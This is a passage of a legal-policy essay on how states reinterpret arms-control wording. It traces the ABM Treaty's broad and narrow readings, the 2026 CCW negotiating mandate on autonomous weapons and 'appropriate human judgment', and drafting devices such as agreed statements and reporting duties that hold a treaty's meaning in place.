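The Vienna Convention's rules cover treaties, and the September report is not a treaty. Even Panama, which wants a treaty, told a preparatory meeting later that month that the report's elements are not binding, according to the United Nations transcript. The report therefore creates no legal duty that Türkiye's statement could reduce.

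Türkiye's statement can still affect customary law, which lawyers identify from what states do and what they accept as legally required. A report that so many states adopted by consensus would be useful evidence of that acceptance. The statement makes the report hard to cite against Türkiye, and if more states made similar statements, the report would be weaker evidence of custom in general.

If the text becomes a treaty, Türkiye's statement will count only as one delegation's view in the negotiating record. The chair's understandings of the definition should count for more, because the chair presented them as the basis on which the whole group had proceeded. Nobody challenged Türkiye's statement at the time, but silence usually counts as acceptance only when the circumstances call for a response. They hardly did here, since the text was not binding and other delegations had no legal position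 to protect.

Türkiye could repeat its reading in a declaration when it joined the treaty. Interpreters could consider the declaration among other arguments if it only explained an unclear term, but if it reduced what the treaty required of Türkiye, it would be a reservation, whatever Türkiye called it. The Vienna Convention forbids reservations that defeat a treaty's purpose, and drafters can prohibit reservations altogether, as they did in the Mine Ban Treaty.

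### Russia's claim about who decides

At the preparatory meeting, Russia said human control was important but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. Türkiye's statement limits how much the text can require, and Russia's position determines who may judge whether a state has met the requirement. If one army required a commander to confirm each of System E's assignments and another relied on a single approval on Monday, both could call their method a form of human control.

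Russia's remark carries even less legal weight than Türkiye's statement as an interpretation of the September report. Russia made it after the adoption, while describing its general policy on regulation, and did not tie it to any paragraph. Austria objected to national interpretations at the same meeting, so the record doesn't show agreement. Russia's view still matters politically, because Russia can block any CCW text that names another judge.

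At the same meeting, the United States and India proposed that states exchange information about their national practice. The United States expected these exchanges to inform the new instrument directly. The exchanges would give outsiders information they now lack, but they could also favour the armed forces that field these weapons first, because their practices would become the examples everyone else discusses. A state that disagreed with a practice would be wise to say so during the exchange.

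### The ABM Treaty and "other physical principles"

The best-documented attempt to make an arms treaty permit more without amending it concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It restricted defences against long-range nuclear missiles, on the theory that neither side would strike first if it could not stop the other's retaliation. The dispute was about three passages:

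- Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic ballistic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.
- Article V banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components that are sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile on land.
- Agreed Statement D, which accompanied the treaty, dealt with future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. The parties would discuss and agree on specific limits for them.

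In 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which included work on lasers in space. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on other physical principles. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had prepared the legal argument.

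Sofaer's broad reading relied on the word "currently" in Article II. He took it to mean that the article described the technology of 1972, so Article V covered only interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. If the treaty had already dealt with lasers, he argued, Statement D would have been unnecessary. He also found signs in the secret negotiating record that the Soviet side had resisted a ban on future technology.

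Defenders of the narrow reading replied that Article II defined a system by its function and that "currently" merely introduced the parts such systems had in 1972. Statement D still had a purpose under this reading, because Article V does not mention fixed land-based systems. The parties could develop and test a laser at a fixed site, but Statement D kept them from deploying it without an agreement.

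| Activity | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Testing an ABM laser at a fixed site on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing an ABM laser in space | Banned | Allowed |
| Deploying an ABM laser in space | Banned | Banned without Soviet agreement |

The narrow reading seems better, since it leaves no passage redundant and keeps the ban in Article V in force as technology advances. The broad reading was not absurd, though. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, came to accept it, while Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, rejected it.

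### How the narrow reading won

The Soviet Union, several American allies and many members of Congress objected at once. Eight days after McFarlane's interview, Secretary of State George Shultz called the broad reading fully justified but announced that the programme would keep to the narrow one.

Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the records and concluded in a series of speeches in 1987 that the Nixon administration had presented the narrow reading to the Senate in 1972. Senator James Buckley, one of two senators to vote against the treaty, had given its ban on testing lasers in space as a reason for opposing it. The Reagan administration had also followed the narrow reading in its reports to Congress before 1985. Nunn warned Reagan that adopting a different reading without the Senate would cause a constitutional confrontation.

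In December 1987, Congress then passed a defence law that limited spending to tests that fitted the narrow reading. In 1988, when the Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it added a condition that the United States would interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time. A different reading would need the Senate's consent or a new statute. In 1993, the Clinton administration formally confirmed the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty.

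No court decided the dispute. The precise wording helped opponents of the new reading, because it is hard to deny that a laser in orbit is space-based. But Sofaer had found a way around that wording, and opponents could resist his reading only because officials had explained the old one in public. They also needed the means to act on their objection. The Soviet Union could respond with weapons of its own, and Congress could cut off funding.

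A Soviet breach of the same treaty shows that an exemption based on purpose gives a party more room to argue than a limit on location. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Nobody could dispute its location, but the Soviet government insisted that it was for tracking objects in space, a purpose the treaty exempted, and did not admit the violation until 1989.

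The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is less protected against reinterpretation than the ABM Treaty was. No Senate vote or agreement with a foreign government binds the Pentagon to a particular reading, and no physical boundary, such as an orbit, marks where the phrase stops applying. Congress could still refuse to fund a weapon, but it would first have to learn that the Pentagon's reading had changed.

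### The mandate of November 2026

At their review conference from 16 to 20 November 2026, the CCW's parties had to decide what to do with the September text. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the committee on the subject, allowed until 2028, with 15 days in each year.

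On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution that urged the CCW to start negotiating "an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine countries abstained. The word "instrument" was broad enough to be acceptable to countries that did not necessarily want a treaty.

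Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, and the talks ran until after 4 a.m. on Saturday. Diplomats spent hours that night on a few words, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Løvold recounts the sequence of events as a treaty supporter.

| Stage | Proposed task | What it would have settled |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | A binding treaty |
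| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Probably a treaty, mostly restating existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" | Probably a treaty, at least in part |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Some of the content, but not the legal form |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Neither |

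Russia reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" as well as "negotiate". The United States wanted voluntary norms, according to JURIST. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write the text and recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Treaty supporters were numerous but did not have consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count, though JURIST describes these states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a looser test. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate, while Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, welcomed the result. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss government release that describes the task as drafting an instrument "aimed at regulating" the use of these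 weapons. Løvold, writing the same day, found "no clear content" in it.

The mandate's wording does not rule out a treaty, although Løvold may be right that the politics now require treaty supporters to look outside the CCW. Diplomats often use "elaborate" for treaties. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted one in 2024. The mandate that led to the CCW's last protocol, adopted in 2003, also referred only to an "instrument". A vague mandate can come to permit a stronger result as well as a weaker one, though the United States or Russia can still block the stronger one.

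Moving the talks to another forum also has drawbacks. South Africa, which wanted negotiations, warned the September meeting against splitting the subject between forums. A treaty among willing states could define control strictly, but it would not bind the armed forces whose interpretations matter most.

### Ways to hold a meaning in place

Drafters can adopt an agreed statement together with the treaty, which makes the statement part of the context for interpreting it under Article 31. The parties could state, for example, that a class of vehicles is never a "specific group of targets". At present, only the chair's spoken understanding makes this clear. Drafters wrote Statement D to close a gap, but Sofaer used it to open a larger one. An agreed statement should therefore specify that it does not narrow any other provision.

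Listed examples make a meaning harder to stretch. If a treaty gives as an example of a weapon outside human control a munition that searches for a class of vehicle and has no recall link, no party can easily claim that System B complies. Lawyers may argue that the drafters deliberately left other weapons off the list, so the treaty also needs a general definition. The Chemical Weapons Convention has both a general definition, which covers any toxic chemical that a state intends for prohibited purposes, and a list of particular chemicals for closer inspection.

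A named interpreter could settle disputes about new systems. The ABM Treaty had a joint commission for such questions, but it could not overrule either government. A tribunal with that power can be disabled if a government blocks appointments to it, as the United States did to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A company and a ministry could more easily name an arbitrator with a security clearance in their contract, and they could attach a dated policy to keep its content fixed.

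A high threshold for amending a treaty protects its wording better than its meaning. In 1985 the United States needed Soviet consent to amend the ABM Treaty, but only a legal opinion to reinterpret it. A very high threshold can even encourage reinterpretation, because it keeps governments from changing the text openly. The Senate's 1988 condition addressed this by requiring approval for new interpretations too. A legislature could attach the same condition to any treaty on autonomous weapons, after making ministers explain on the record how the treaty applies to weapons like System B.

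Most of these devices work only if somebody notices the change, so reporting duties are the most useful for internal directives. Since 2017, US law has required the president to report changes in the legal and policy framework for using military force. Congress could likewise require the Pentagon to send congressional committees, within 30 days, any legal opinion that changes what counts as "appropriate" judgment. Some of these opinions would have to stay secret, but the committees already handle secret material.

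### The case for letting meanings change

States may abandon a treaty whose wording cannot be adapted. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, nine years after restoring the narrow reading. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because of the threat from Russia. A state that leaves a treaty is released from all its obligations under it, including those it did not object to. Looser wording on mines might have kept the five states in the treaty and bound by its rules on clearing minefields and helping victims.

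The ABM Treaty is weaker evidence for this argument than it looks. The Bush administration wanted to deploy land-based missile interceptors to defend the whole country. The treaty banned such a defence on either reading, since Sofaer's argument concerned the development and testing of new technology. A more flexible interpretation of lasers would not have saved the treaty. The parties had also changed the treaty openly before, agreeing in 1974 to reduce the number of permitted sites from two to one.

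A looser wording of the Mine Ban Treaty might have kept the five members that left, but if it had let them lay mines whenever they judged the threat serious enough, their membership would have protected fewer people. They also had to give six months' notice, which gave other governments time to respond, whereas a ministry can adopt a new reading of "appropriate" in a human-control requirement without having to warn anyone.

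Drafters can let a treaty's terms change without letting each party change them alone. In 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok family of nerve agents to the convention's lists through a simpler procedure than a full amendment. A treaty on autonomous weapons could use the same method for a limit on search time. If air defences improved and six minutes became too short for System B, a member that wanted eight would have to propose it and give the others its reasons. The limit would stay at six until they agreed.
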